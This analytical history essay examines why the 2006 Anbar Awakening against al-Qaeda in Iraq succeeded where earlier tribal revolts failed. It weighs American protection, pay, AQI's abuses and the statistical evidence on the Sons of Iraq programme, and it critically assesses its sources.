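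It is less clear what the council wanted from the Americans. Biddle and colleagues write that the council decided to support the coalition, which accepted its recruits but failed to protect its leaders. Smith and MacFarland write that the council meant to fight both the coalition and AQI, and that it was short of men and divided by tribal vendettas. Musings on Iraq (2008) also says it opposed both. If the last two accounts are right, the council went without American protection partly by choice, and its own feuds were partly to blame for its collapse.

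Much of this history relies on the accounts of coalition officers. Biddle and colleagues say they based their description of the four attempts solely on their own interviews, all with US and allied officers, although they also cite books and press reports. Their notes on the four attempts cite only three recordings, one of which they cite for every attempt. These officers were well placed to know how many soldiers the Americans sent, but much less so to know why a Nimr tribesman went home or whether the elders in Ramadi would have accepted American guards.

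The evidence for the revolt at al-Qaim is stronger, because Knarr and his colleagues also interviewed Albu Mahal leaders and the former commander of the Desert Protectors. But they did the interviews in 2010 and 2011, when having opposed AQI early was something to be proud of.

### Ramadi in the summer of 2006

The tribes around Ramadi kept a low profile after the council's collapse. On 7 June 2006, the same day an American airstrike killed Zarqawi north of Baghdad, Colonel Sean MacFarland's brigade of the US 1st Armored Division took over responsibility for the city. The Ramadi police were authorised to have 3,386 officers and claimed about 420, but fewer than 100 turned up on any given day. Insurgents controlled the main hospital and moved freely almost everywhere outside the government centre.

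Earlier American units had mostly lived in large bases on the city's outskirts and driven in to fight. MacFarland's brigade instead put small outposts inside the city. A company of tanks or infantry would occupy a defensible building in a disputed neighbourhood and stay there, and Iraqi soldiers and police joined it later. Once a neighbourhood was manageable, the brigade handed it over to Iraqi police and used the freed troops to set up outposts elsewhere.

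The brigade had four outposts by the end of June. AQI attacked each new one, and Smith and MacFarland write that AQI took heavy casualties in a citywide battle on 24 July. In nine months, the brigade and its attached units had 85 killed and more than 500 wounded.

Even with five battalions, MacFarland had too few troops to hold the city. He needed local police, and only the sheikhs could supply them. The sheikhs remembered what had happened to the People's Council, and American officers had been telling them that US troops would leave soon and that Iraqis must look after their own security. The brigade now told them it would stay as long as it took to defeat the terrorists. It authorised screened members of tribal militias to carry weapons and guard their own areas as auxiliary police. In a few cases it also planned to put armoured vehicles on the roads leading to important sheikhs' homes.

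Sheikh Ahmed of the Albu Risha tribe told Lieutenant Colonel Tony Deane, who commanded a battalion west of the city, that recruiting had failed because young men signed up and went home, where AQI threatened them, and they did not come back. Deane proposed holding recruiting drives on tribal land and sending recruits to training the same day, to "only force them to be brave once". The first drive took place on 4 July at Ahmed's family compound.

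AQI fired mortars at the compound, and Deane offered to cancel the recruiting drive, but Ahmed refused. Eighty men joined that day, compared with 12 to 20 at earlier drives. The Institute for the Study of War counts 950 recruits in August, and Smith and MacFarland write that nearly 4,000 men joined between June and December. The Iraqi government paid their wages, and the brigade placed the first new stations where recruits would defend their own tribes.

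AQI struck back on 21 August with a huge vehicle bomb at one of these stations. The surviving policemen refused shelter at a nearby base and were patrolling again that day. AQI also killed Sheikh Khaled of the Albu Jassim, who had helped to open a police station, and held his body for four days so his family could not bury him according to Muslim custom. Stars and Stripes reported that MacFarland later called this AQI's "decisive miscalculation", though nobody saw it as a turning point at the time. The murder may well have brought hesitant tribes into the open, but it cannot explain why men began to join the police, because it came almost seven weeks after the first successful recruitment drive.

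### Sheikh Sattar and the September declaration

Sattar was Ahmed's younger and more flamboyant brother, and he became the family's spokesman when Ahmed turned to its business. Deane remembered his spotless robes, his chrome-plated pistol with ivory grips, and how he drew everyone's attention. He had also heard that Sattar was a little shady and not the brains of the operation. According to the 2009 post on Musings on Iraq, Sattar had run a criminal business that AQI tried to take over. Long War Journal's *Anbar sheiks ‘feel deep sense of abandonment’* describes the Albu Risha as a historically minor tribe.

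On 2 September about 20 sheikhs met Deane at Sattar's compound, declared themselves an emergency council, and offered to fight AQI alongside the coalition. They also wanted to remove the provincial governor, Mamoun Sami Rashid. MacFarland came on 9 September to hear their programme, which included a promise to treat an attack on US troops as an attack on their own tribes. He later said the programme was very close to what he would have written himself. Sattar publicly announced the Awakening on 14 September.

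MacFarland's superiors at the Marine headquarters for Anbar wanted to work through the governor and were negotiating with more senior sheikhs who had left for Jordan. Their intelligence chief warned that Sattar might not be trustworthy. MacFarland compared Sattar to a flotation device that the coast guard hadn't approved, which was still better than nothing. The council agreed not to pursue the governor's removal, and in return the brigade worked with it. On 8 October the Iraqi Interior Ministry authorised Sattar to organise two groups of 750 men in Ramadi.

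Counts of the movement's strength differ widely. Smith and MacFarland put more than 50 sheikhs at the 9 September meeting, while Knarr and colleagues count 40 who signed the proclamation with Sattar on 14 September. The 2008 post on Musings on Iraq repeats Sattar's figure of 25 of Anbar's 31 tribes, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the tribes on Ramadi's eastern outskirts were still only making tentative contact in late October. Knarr and colleagues count 18 of the 21 tribes in the Ramadi area as part of the movement by December.

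A sheikh who signed did not necessarily send his men to fight either. Smith and MacFarland write that more cautious sheikhs were happy to let Sattar take the early risks. Recruitment began to fall in September, and Deane sensed that the tribes had already given the police half their able-bodied men and needed the rest at home. In its first weeks the movement seems to have depended on the Albu Risha family and a handful of neighbouring tribes, mostly west and north of the city.

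The sheikhs had little influence in the city centre, where no tribe was dominant. When a Ramadi police commander went to collect 20 trained policemen from the Jazeera area to the north, they refused to serve in the city. Their tribal leader backed them, saying that people there should clean up their own mess. A Marine battalion eventually got its first large group of city policemen, 120 of them, from a list drawn up by Governor Mamoun, whom Sattar's council had wanted to remove.

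Few outsiders expected this to succeed. In August the Marines' senior intelligence officer in Anbar had reported that US and Iraqi forces could no longer defeat the insurgency militarily, and the Washington Post published his conclusions three days before Sattar's announcement. On 18 October about 60 insurgents paraded through central Ramadi with rifles and rocket launchers to celebrate their caliphate. Nine days later marines and Iraqi soldiers seized a building on the same street, turned it into a security station and stayed.

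### Sufia, Fallujah and Baghdad

On 25 November the movement faced the kind of attack that had destroyed the earlier movements. Thirty to forty AQI gunmen drove into Albu Soda territory in Sufia, east of Ramadi, where a sheikh who was considering joining the Awakening had set up checkpoints. They killed tribesmen and looted and burned houses. Some residents escaped across the Euphrates by boat and alerted an Iraqi army post.

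Captain Travis Patriquin, an Arabic speaker whom the sheikhs trusted, learned by telephone what was happening. The brigade cancelled a battalion-sized operation hours before it was due to start and sent that force to Sufia. Because the Americans couldn't tell the gunmen from the tribesmen, they flew jets low overhead and fired artillery into empty fields to frighten the gunmen into leaving. They knew whom to attack when they saw one of the fleeing cars dragging a body. Aircraft destroyed several of the cars, and by nightfall several companies of infantry and some tanks had reinforced the tribe.

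Within two months every tribe in Sufia and neighbouring Julaybah had declared for the Awakening. Granovetter's threshold model predicts this kind of slow start followed by a rush, and there is some evidence that the later sheikhs had waited to see what happened to Sattar. But that evidence is the impression of American officers, and a visible rescue would also have persuaded sheikhs who did not care what their neighbours did.

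The revolt needed more than Ramadi's example to spread to Fallujah. Knarr and colleagues write that the sheikhs there were more independent and paid less attention to Ramadi, and that progress came only when extra Iraqi and American troops arrived in 2007 and moved into the small towns around the city that supplied the insurgents. In Baghdad and elsewhere, the movement took the form of guards called the Sons of Iraq. Biddle and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of them joined after April 2007, when the surge was well under way.

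Kilcullen credits the surge for the fifth revolt's success after four had failed. This is plausible for Fallujah and Baghdad, but most tribes in the Ramadi area had already joined the revolt when Bush announced the surge on 10 January 2007, and the troops who made the Ramadi revolt possible were already in Iraq. Kilcullen also notes that Bush's announcement did not mention the Awakening or local guard units, and that headquarters could at most claim to have noticed the movement in time and supported it.

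AQI continued to kill the movement's leaders. In June 2007 it assassinated Sheikh Gaoud, a former governor who had helped form one of the tribal councils. Sattar met President Bush in Anbar on 3 September and was killed by a bomb ten days later.

Unlike the People's Council, the Awakening survived the loss of its leader, and Ahmed took his brother's place. By then it depended much less on any one man. Anbar's police had grown from 3,500 in October 2006 to 21,500 in June 2007, and American troops were stationed beside many of them.

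### Comparing the attempts

| Attempt | Grievance | Pay | Protection | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albu Nimr, 2004 | AQI's brutality | US money and weapons in return for police service | A dozen Special Forces soldiers | A large, cohesive tribe |
| Hamza Brigade, 2005 | Killings, strict religious law, lost smuggling income | Part of the bargain, details unclear | Little, and uncoordinated | Albu Mahal, with some Albu Nimr |
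| Desert Protectors, late 2005 | As for the Hamza Brigade, after a defeat | US equipment, then army and police jobs | A major offensive, then a large garrison | US Special Forces |
| Anbar People's Council, 2005–06 | AQI's crimes and seizure of smuggling income | Police jobs | None for the leaders | 17 elders and insurgent commanders |
| Ramadi, 2006–07 | Murdered sheikhs, lost business and prestige | Police wages and bonuses | Five battalions, outposts inside the city, rescue under attack | A junior sheikh from a minor tribe |

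Biddle and colleagues write that in every attempt the tribes had grown sick of AQI's brutality and agreed to defend their communities in return for American or Iraqi money. Neither grievance nor pay alone can therefore explain why four organisations collapsed and one survived. The amount or reliability of pay might have mattered, but the accounts of the early attempts give no wage figures to compare. Differences in leadership would have favoured the People's Council, which collapsed, since it had a wider popular base than the Albu Risha and included experienced insurgents.

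Protection fits the outcomes much better. Three of the four failed organisations collapsed while AQI was attacking them and the Americans did little to help. The Desert Protectors are the exception, but a garrison kept their home district secure. In Ramadi, the outposts came in June, the recruits in July and the declaration in September. The protected recruits were also paid, so we cannot tell from Ramadi alone whether they would have come forward without wages.

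The early revolts also fit poorly with the strongest version of Kalyvas's argument about control. The Albu Nimr, the Albu Mahal and the Ramadi elders took up arms or joined the police while AQI was still strong and before any other force could hold their areas. They were willing to fight without a garrison but seem to have lacked a way to survive. Their defeats do fit his prediction that such revolts will not last.

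Other things also changed between January and September 2006. Zarqawi died, the sectarian war grew much worse, and AQI's murders brought younger and more aggressive sheikhs to prominence. Smith and MacFarland add that these younger men feared the Americans would abandon them to AQI and the Iranian-backed militias. Any of these changes could have made the sheikhs of Ramadi more willing to take a risk. None of them can explain al-Qaim, where US and Iraqi troops and local tribesmen had been keeping AQI out since November 2005, before the Samarra bombing and while Zarqawi was still alive.

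## What witnesses and captured documents say about al-Qaeda's abuses

American protection explains why the revolt in Ramadi survived, but not why people in Anbar wanted to revolt. Most accounts attribute that to AQI's cruelty. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who later fought AQI, or from papers that US troops seized and US officials chose to release. The historian Carter Malkasian accepts that AQI was violent but denies that its violence turned the tribes against it.

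### What Anbaris told the Marines

Montgomery and McWilliams interviewed Iraqis in Anbar in February and March 2009, mostly sheikhs, officers, politicians and clerics. Their fullest account of ordinary life under AQI comes from a police officer's wife in Ramadi, whom they call Miriam.

She said AQI went after the police first. Its men left notes on doorsteps at night ordering policemen to resign and ask forgiveness in a mosque, then offered those who had lost their jobs a lot of money to join. They took people who would not cooperate from their homes, stripped them and whipped them in public with a bicycle chain or a cable. If that failed, they killed them. In Ramadan 2005 they hanged her 16-year-old neighbour from a flagpole.

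Miriam's cousin's husband was badly burned when AQI blew up a tanker at his police station. He stayed at home because AQI had taken over the hospital. Women working for AQI got into the house by pretending they wanted to discuss some sewing, and saw him there. Gunmen then took him away, weighted his legs with rocks and put him in the river. AQI also controlled the sale of fuel, and the commander in Miriam's area refused to let her buy any.

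By her account, the killing spread from policemen to people with weaker ties to the Americans. AQI killed doctors for treating Americans, clerics for liking them, and the wives and children of policemen. It also killed three young men on their way to Baghdad because it took their rings with precious stones as a sign that they were Shia. The men were Sunnis and former policemen, and their families recognised the bodies.

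Thamer al-Assafi, a cleric who taught at Anbar's university, said foreign fighters, mostly Syrians, had gathered in the province around the time Baghdad fell. Residents collected money and hired vehicles to send them away, but the fighters settled in nearby villages. They then tried to control the local mosques, and Assafi and other clerics preached against them, according to *Understanding the Anbar Awakening*, the Washington Examiner's review of the interviews. Assafi said AQI drowned some of the people who sided with the clerics and beheaded others in the desert. In 2005 AQI attacked a mosque and killed the head of the Sunni Endowment, the body that runs Sunni mosques. Assafi, who was also attacked, said American troops 200 yards away did nothing.

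The sheikhs had their own grievances. Major General Kelly, in his foreword to the interviews, writes that AQI increasingly directed its violence at them and began to damage their businesses. He thinks they turned against AQI and sought help from the Americans in order to survive. Sheikh Sattar had lost income, and AQI had killed his father and several of his brothers, partly to punish their defiance and partly to seize his business, according to Musings on Iraq.

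All these people spoke to Marine officers, through interpreters, after their side had won. None had stayed with AQI to the end. Three people took notes on Miriam's interview instead of recording it, then merged the notes and let her correct the draft. A Marine officer whose aid work she praised at length was in the room. Some accounts also exaggerated numbers. When AQI attacked Sheikh Jassim's tribe at Sufia in November 2006, he faced 850 men according to the Washington Examiner's reviewer, but 30 to 40 gunmen according to Smith and MacFarland. The reviewer, a former Marine Corps analyst, acknowledges that estimates vary widely and that the Iraqi accounts are sometimes melodramatic.

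But Assafi also told the Marines that the only terrorism in Iraq before the Americans came was the state's own, and that people began to hate the Americans when they drove armoured vehicles through a peaceful demonstration in Ramadi. Miriam said she feared the Americans as well as the insurgents, and that some of her neighbours were helping AQI. These statements make it less likely that the two were simply saying what the Marines wanted to hear. Their separate accounts of men being weighted down and drowned in the river also support each other, although both could have been repeating a well-known rumour.

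The interviews are therefore good evidence that AQI killed people in these ways, but weak evidence of how often it did so and even weaker evidence of why a particular tribe changed sides.

### Warnings from al-Qaeda's leadership

Al-Qaeda's leaders abroad were worried about AQI's conduct while it was still gaining ground. On 9 July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Zarqawi that the struggle was as much political as military, according to a synopsis, *Zawahiri Letter Summary*. He urged Zarqawi to build unity with ordinary Muslims and their scholars. The Washington Times (2005) quoted his warning that Muslims would never find "the scenes of slaughtering" palatable. He meant the beheading of hostages, and he suggested shooting captives instead, as the Washington Examiner's *The al-Zawahiri Letter* notes. He also objected to Zarqawi's attacks on the Shia. These were his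 sharpest complaints, and they reveal little about how AQI treated the Sunnis of Anbar.

Some people doubted that Zawahiri wrote the letter. When ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, released it in *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005), it expressed the "highest confidence" that the letter was authentic. Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of al-Qaeda* concluded that the text alone could not prove this, but that nothing in it suggested a forgery. American forces had intercepted the letter before it reached Zarqawi, according to Garamone's *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (2005).

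In a second letter, dated December 2005, a writer who signed himself Atiyah told Zarqawi that the letter the Americans had published was genuine and that he should study it. American forces found Atiyah's letter in the house where they killed Zarqawi in June 2006, and the Iraqi government released it that September, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006). The centre, at West Point, could not identify the writer then, but now names him as Atiyah Abd al-Rahman in *`Atiyah's Letter to Zarqawi*. Both letters reached the public through governments at war with al-Qaeda, so each is only limited confirmation of the other.

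Atiyah told Zarqawi to take every precaution against killing any Sunni scholar or tribal leader whom people obeyed and respected, even men al-Qaeda knew to be traitors, if the public loved them. He said sheikhs like prestige, so Zarqawi should consult them, praise them and never let them think al-Qaeda was usurping their position. He also told Zarqawi not to rush to correct people's religious habits. Atiyah had been in Algeria in 1994 and 1995, when an Islamist movement seemed about to take power, and he believed it had destroyed itself by oppressing and alienating the population.

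Atiyah also predicted what would happen in Anbar nine months later. "They may fear you today because you are strong," he wrote, but if people saw AQI weaken, they would turn against it. Kalyvas would expect the same. Atiyah's advice was explicitly temporary. He wanted Zarqawi to overlook people's faults until al-Qaeda had complete authority or something close to it, after which it could act differently. He thought al-Qaeda had to be gentle because it was weak, the reverse of Olson's bandit, who becomes gentler once he is secure.

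Atiyah wrote from Waziristan, in Pakistan, and admitted that poor communications might have given him a mistaken picture. His letter is strong evidence of what al-Qaeda's leaders feared but only indirect evidence of what AQI did. Other captured letters mentioned by the Combating Terrorism Center are much more direct evidence, because they set out AQI's procedures for assassinating sheikhs and popular religious figures. AQI was killing elders of the Anbar People's Council within weeks of Atiyah's letter, although the letter may not have arrived by then.

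### Complaints from insurgents and AQI's list of its mistakes

Other Sunni insurgents had complained about Zarqawi from the start. *Dysfunction and Decline* (Fishman 2009), a study for the same West Point centre, reports that men of the 1920 Revolution Brigade protested to him in 2003, before AQI existed, about murderous attacks on civilians. In October 2005 AQI gunmen killed two fighters of the Islamic Army of Iraq, one of the most powerful insurgent groups, at Taji. A year later, in a video appeal to bin Laden, a man calling himself Abu Usamah al-Iraqi said that AQI had begun killing religious scholars on mere suspicion, and that it planted bombs outside houses, schools and hospitals and under electric generators.

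These complaints are useful because the people who made them also hated the Americans and had no wish to please them. But they were AQI's rivals, so AQI's private letters provide a check on their claims. In January 2007 the leaders of Ansar al-Sunnah, a jihadist group and AQI's closest ally, accused AQI of kidnapping, torturing and killing Ansar members. Abu Ayyub al-Masri, who led AQI after Zarqawi's death, offered to hand over any guilty man for beheading and said he would carry the Ansar leader's shoes on his head. He would hardly have written this if he thought the charge was invented.

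In a 2007 report, a local commander told his superiors that AQI had assassinated a leader of the Rabii tribe and 65 other people for working with the Iraqi government. The tribe had close ties to another insurgent group, which began setting up roadblocks to catch AQI's men. Twelve of that group's members died in the fighting that followed. Fishman warns that the commander may have exaggerated or invented his reasons. If the report is roughly true, AQI could start a feud with an insurgent group even by killing only people it called collaborators.

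US forces also captured an anonymous AQI member's account of what had gone wrong. Fishman sorts the complaints under nine headings. The main one is that AQI failed to understand Iraqis, and some foreign volunteers arrived without knowing that many Shia lived in Iraq. The others are unreliable smugglers in Syria, volunteers misled by propaganda, emirs who would not share men or money, tension between foreigners and Iraqis, suicide bombers who changed their minds, too many leaders, poor cooperation between specialists, and badly distributed funds. The AQI member mocked the number of emirs, who included an Emir of Tents and an Emir of Kitchen.

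Killing too many Sunnis is not one of the nine. This is some evidence against the view that AQI's members saw brutality as the cause of their defeat, though a man writing for his own organisation might well have avoided the subject. Abu Turab al-Jaza'iri, who led AQI's men in Samarra, did admit to excessive bloodshed in a 2008 interview with a Qatari newspaper, and blamed young fighters whom nobody controlled.

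Troops collected these papers unsystematically on the battlefield, and Fishman says nobody can know how representative they are. His centre would not vouch for their accuracy or authenticity. American officials also had reasons to publicise papers that embarrassed AQI. Fox News (2015) quotes a US spokesman telling reporters that, according to seized documents, the Sunni fighters' alliance with the Americans was the biggest blow to AQI. Most of the letters Fishman uses also date from after Sattar's declaration, and several concern Baghdad or Mosul. They are better evidence of how AQI behaved than of why the sheikhs of Ramadi acted in the summer of 2006.

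### What AQI earned and paid

The account books avoid some of these problems, because AQI's clerks wrote them at the time to track money. RAND's *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010) examines two sets of captured records on finances, payroll and organisation. One covers a single sector of Anbar and the other covers AQI's administration for the whole province, according to SIWPS's *RAND Monograph Discussion*.

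AQI in Anbar took in $4.3 million between June 2005 and May 2006 according to Mahajan's *Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq*, or nearly $4.5 million according to *The Economics of Al-Qaeda in Iraq* (2010). More than half came from selling stolen goods. Over $500,000 was "spoils", which Mahajan presumes AQI took from Shia or from people it accused of collaborating. Very little seems to have come from stolen oil, contrary to a common belief. AQI also extorted money and sent a substantial surplus out of the province.

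These records are the best evidence that AQI was taking people's property in Anbar before the revolt, because AQI kept them itself and they end four months before Sattar's declaration. The sums were small for a province of well over a million people, perhaps three or four dollars a head in a year. Victims lost more than the records show, because stolen goods sell for less than they are worth and a murdered owner's business may never reopen. Theft on this scale could not have impoverished the whole population, but it could have ruined particular families if AQI concentrated on them. The records do not settle whether it did, because the main categories of income do not identify the owners.

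The captured financial records don't confirm the most common story about the tribes, that AQI took over their smuggling. Most of the recorded money came from stolen goods, spoils and cars. AQI may have recorded smuggling profits from al-Qaim in another sector's books or under another label.

AQI's fighters were badly paid. Mahajan gives a base wage of 60,000 dinars a month, about $41, plus about $20 for each dependant, so a man with a wife and three children would have received about $121. Fighters' households got roughly a quarter of the average in Anbar, for work that often got them killed. Miriam's story of AQI offering policemen a lot of money is hard to reconcile with these wages, unless AQI paid recruits from the police much more than others. *Insurgent Compensation*, a later economics article on the same question, points out that the finding rests on few documents.

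### Malkasian's dissent

Malkasian draws on the low pay in *Illusions of Victory* (2017), his book on Anbar. Lynch, an army officer who reviewed it, sets out an argument with three parts, the first of which concerns violence. AQI intimidated or killed people who worked with the Americans or the Iraqi government, but it murdered relatively few other Sunni civilians. Shia death squads and the Iraqi government killed far more Sunnis, and many Sunnis came to see AQI as one of the few forces on their side. Malkasian calls the stories of AQI's violence against Sunni civilians a "rumor that American ears anxiously accepted".

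Second, Malkasian argues that AQI's ideas were fairly popular in many parts of Anbar. It recruited steadily before the Awakening and again after the Islamic State rose, even though it paid less than private jobs and too little to make up for the danger of attacking American troops. He concludes that religious leaders could attract young men by calling for a jihad against infidel invaders.

His own explanation is that weaker tribes saw that an alliance with the Americans could raise them above stronger ones. Sattar and his allies also resented AQI for pushing aside the established tribal leaders and disrupting the tribes' control of the smuggling routes. On this account, the Awakening began as an opportunistic commitment by three families, although its manifesto had 25 signatures.

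McCary (2009), a former US Army intelligence officer in Anbar, agrees in *The Anbar Awakening* that interests mattered most, but gives more weight to AQI's conduct. He writes that the tribes' alliance with AQI weakened as the group intimidated people and took over the tribes' ways of making money. As Musings on Iraq summarises him, the sheikhs first saw AQI as helpers against an occupier who was breaking up Iraq's institutions, but by 2006 they saw AQI as the intruder and the Americans as an ally who would restore their authority. *Anbar* (2011), from the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, likewise attributes the sheikhs' original resistance to their belief that the Americans and the Shia-led government were undercutting them. So the sheikhs may have wanted to protect their authority throughout and changed their minds about who threatened it.

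McCary argues from captured letters that AQI's brutality did not cause Sunnis to turn on it. After AQI killed Sheikh Nasser of the Albu Fahd for dealing with the Americans, The Times of London reported that his murder had provoked Sunnis to turn on al-Qaeda. The letters show that sheikhs of his tribe instead went to AQI and pledged their loyalty. But a pledge to the men who have just murdered your leader is weak evidence of what you think of them. The murder worked at the time, as Kalyvas would expect, but the sheikhs could still have hated AQI and waited for a safer moment to act.

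McCary also gives weight to AQI's claim to rule Anbar, made formally in October 2006 when it proclaimed the Islamic State of Iraq. Fishman thinks this claim and the war on the Shia were AQI's two great mistakes. The proclamation came a month after Sattar's, so it cannot have started the revolt in Ramadi, although it may have brought in others. Both also think the prospect of an American withdrawal mattered. Fishman believes it made the sheikhs realise that AQI might end up governing them, while McCary believes it made the Americans look less dangerous in the long run. McCary's view is compatible with MacFarland's promise to stay, since a sheikh could reasonably have wanted the Americans to stay until AQI was beaten and then leave.

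### Testing the claims against the documents

Malkasian's first claim depends partly on who counts as a collaborator. Most of the victims identified in the sources fit his description, including policemen, recruits, and sheikhs who dealt with the Americans. But AQI also counted doctors, voters, and policemen's wives and children as collaborators. A policeman's child is a civilian by any normal standard, and the claim is less reassuring if such children count as exceptions.

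If AQI killed almost only people who helped its enemies, the risk of staying (d in the decision rule) was low for an ordinary household. The risk was higher for sheikhs because AQI wanted their authority and trade, and a sheikh could lose both, and his life, without having helped the Americans. This would explain why the revolt started among sheikhs whose families AQI had attacked, and why most households joined only after their leaders and American troops had made it safer.

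Neither the interviews nor the captured papers contain a count that would show whether Shia death squads killed more Sunnis than AQI did. The comparison probably matters less in Anbar than in Baghdad, because nearly everyone in Anbar was Sunni and a resident of Ramadi was much more likely to meet an AQI gunman than a Shia death squad. Malkasian thinks the death squads drove Sunnis towards AQI, whereas Fishman thinks Sunnis blamed AQI for provoking attacks it could not protect them from. The captured papers do establish what Zarqawi intended. Montgomery and McWilliams write that in early 2004 he proposed to al-Qaeda's leaders a war on the Shia to radicalise Iraq's Sunnis.

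The evidence is mixed on whether AQI's fighters shared its ideology. Their low pay suggests that they had motives other than money, but these could have included revenge, fear of AQI or a wish to drive out the Americans. The anonymous AQI member complained that Iraqi recruits had never studied al-Qaeda's doctrine, and Fishman concludes from this that their motives remained tribal, nationalist and financial. Many Anbaris may have supported the fight against the invaders without accepting AQI's rules at home. In 2007 the Islamic Army publicly criticized AQI for some of these rules, including bans on satellite television and on women walking outside without a full face veil.

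Malkasian's third claim is the best supported, since Kelly, McCary and Fishman all mention the sheikhs' lost trade or authority. It is also much closer to the common account than it first seems, because seizing a sheikh's trade and killing his brothers to get it is predation, even if the trade was smuggling. Malkasian differs on who suffered most from AQI's predation and denies that the public as a whole rose against it, but his argument still leaves AQI's treatment of the tribes as part of the cause.

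Sattar had reason to want revenge and also stood to gain from an American alliance, so it is hard to tell whether grievance or ambition moved him. Even less is known about the ordinary residents of Ramadi who neither joined AQI nor fought it.

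## What the statistics say about payments, troops and the revolt

The same men in Ramadi received both American protection and police wages, so we can't tell from events there which mattered more. From 2007 the Americans tried a similar combination across much of central and western Iraq, and their headquarters recorded attacks by district, which lets researchers compare dozens of places. These records are fairly good evidence about whether side-switching reduced violence, but much weaker evidence about why people switched.

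### A large programme with poor records

In June 2007 the US military began hiring former insurgents, and people who had quietly supported them, to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods. Commanders paid these Sons of Iraq from a fund meant for urgent relief and reconstruction. The programme cost about $370 million between 2007 and 2009, according to *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR). The real total was probably higher, since the auditors found that the military's project records did not cover all the spending, and another count puts wages at more than $400 million by January 2009.

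Guards were usually paid about $300 a month, more than twice what AQI had paid a fighter with a wife and three children in 2005–06. Biddle and colleagues put the number of guards at 100,000 by the end of 2007, under more than 200 contracts, but by another count only a little over 60,000 were on the American payroll that December. In July and August 2008 the military listed every member by name and found almost 100,000 people under 779 agreements in nine provinces.

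Most of the Sons of Iraq served outside Anbar. In SIGIR's breakdown of about 93,000 members, more than half were in Baghdad and only about 4,000 were in Anbar, where many tribesmen had joined the police instead. Figures for the group therefore show how the movement spread, but little about how it began.

The auditors examined 98 project files, chosen from the largest agreements in each command. Only one contained any evidence that the guards had done the work. In 35 cases, officers had handed the full estimated payroll to one leader, with no deductions for absences. Where officers made each guard sign for his wages, fewer appeared. One brigade paid 454 of the 545 men on its register, at about $115 each for the month. Pay under another contract worked out at $240 a month.

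Several commanders told the auditors that leaders kept part of the money, and one thought some of it probably went to a local insurgent group as protection money. A US Army captain pleaded guilty to stealing about $690,000, most of it meant for the guards.

SIGIR concluded that nobody could assess the programme's effectiveness. The military had set no measures of success, and the auditors could not separate the guards' effect from that of the extra troops. The auditors did not dispute commanders' examples of the guards' help, such as guards in Diyala telling US forces where to find 261 roadside bombs. The military also argued that the vehicles the guards saved from bombs were worth more than the contracts.

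The poor records make it hard to explain the revolt by pay. The $300 is a contract price, and nobody knows how much of it reached the fighters. The auditors wondered whether the Americans were really buying guard duty or had some other purpose. A monthly cash payment would also have strengthened a leader against his local rivals, so it could have persuaded leaders to switch sides even where their men received little.

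### Violence before and after the guards formed

The most careful study of the guards' effect is the 2012 article by Biddle and colleagues. They used 193,264 incidents that the American-led headquarters logged between February 2004 and December 2008. Each entry records a use of force by coalition or Iraqi troops, insurgents or militias, with its date, place and type. They also interviewed seventy American and allied officers who had served in Iraq between 2006 and 2008, covering 22 of the 25 districts where 90 percent of the violence in 2006 took place.

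They asked whether the surge reduced violence by itself or only in combination with the Sunni insurgents who changed sides, which they call synergy. If the surge was enough, violence should have been falling quickly before the local guards formed. If the guards mattered, it should have fallen faster afterwards.

The researchers learned from the officers which month guards formed in 36 areas, each the territory of a particular military unit, and used payment records to date two more. For each of the 38 areas, they converted each month's incidents to a percentage of that area's worst month. They fitted one straight line to the three months before the guards formed and another to the three months after. In an area whose worst month had 200 incidents, a fall of five points a month means ten fewer incidents each month than the month before.

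| Areas | Number | Trend improved after guards formed | Average monthly change before | Average monthly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | Fell 2.5 points | Fell 5.8 points |
| Guards formed before August 2007 | 18 | 14 | Rose 1.5 points | Fell 8.6 points |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 17 | Fell 1.9 points | Fell 7.0 points |
| Violence above half its peak | 15 | 14 | Rose 6.9 points | Fell 10.9 points |
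| Violence still rising | 19 | 19 | Rose 7.1 points | Fell 9.8 points |

They estimate that if violence had kept falling at the earlier, slower rate, it would have been no lower in July 2008, when the last surge brigade left, than in mid-2006. It might have taken more than three years of fighting at surge strength to bring violence down to the level Iraq reached within months of the guards' formation.

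Their explanation is that many of the guards were former insurgents who could identify their old comrades, safe houses and bomb workshops, and that American troops protected the guards when the insurgents retaliated.

Fourteen areas did not fit. Biddle and colleagues explain most of these as special cases, such as quiet areas or places with exceptionally many troops. In part of Diyala province, for example, about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops reduced violence steeply without guards, but the Americans could not have kept up that density across the country. Only three areas clearly support the view that the surge alone reduced violence. Explaining exceptions after seeing them is weaker than testing a prediction, but the result favours the guards even if all fourteen areas are counted against them.

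Violence eventually fell across most of Iraq, so where it was still rising it would probably have started to fall at some point with or without guards. This makes the perfect score in the last row weaker evidence that the guards made a difference. The score also depends on the definition of "rising". The article describes three other areas, Ash Sharqat, Salman Pak and Taji, where violence was still climbing when the guards formed and peaked only afterwards, but all three are among the fourteen that did not fit.

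In 12 of the 38 areas the guards formed in May or June 2007, and the national total of incidents began to fall in May. Comparing each area before and after its guards formed therefore cannot separate their effect from whatever was improving the whole country. That would require similar areas where no guards formed. In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, a set of letters to the journal that published the study, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues object that the sample leaves those areas out. It also includes only one neighbourhood of Baghdad east of the Tigris and omits Sadr City, the stronghold of the largest Shia militia.

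Biddle and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They had no systematic data on how many guards each area had, and troop numbers and tactics were not independent of events on the ground. After February 2007, General David Petraeus, the new commander, imposed much the same methods everywhere, so the study cannot separate the effect of 30,000 extra soldiers from that of the new tactics. It also has no differences in pay to compare, because US policy was to offer the guards wages.

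### Disputes over the trend and its causes

Hagan and colleagues also argue that straight trend lines hide how violence changed. In eight areas that the study counts as support, they say, violence was already falling before the guards formed and did not drop suddenly afterwards. Without those eight, the share of areas that support the thesis falls from 63 to 42 percent. In Karkh, in central Baghdad, incidents had dropped to roughly their later level months before any guards appeared.

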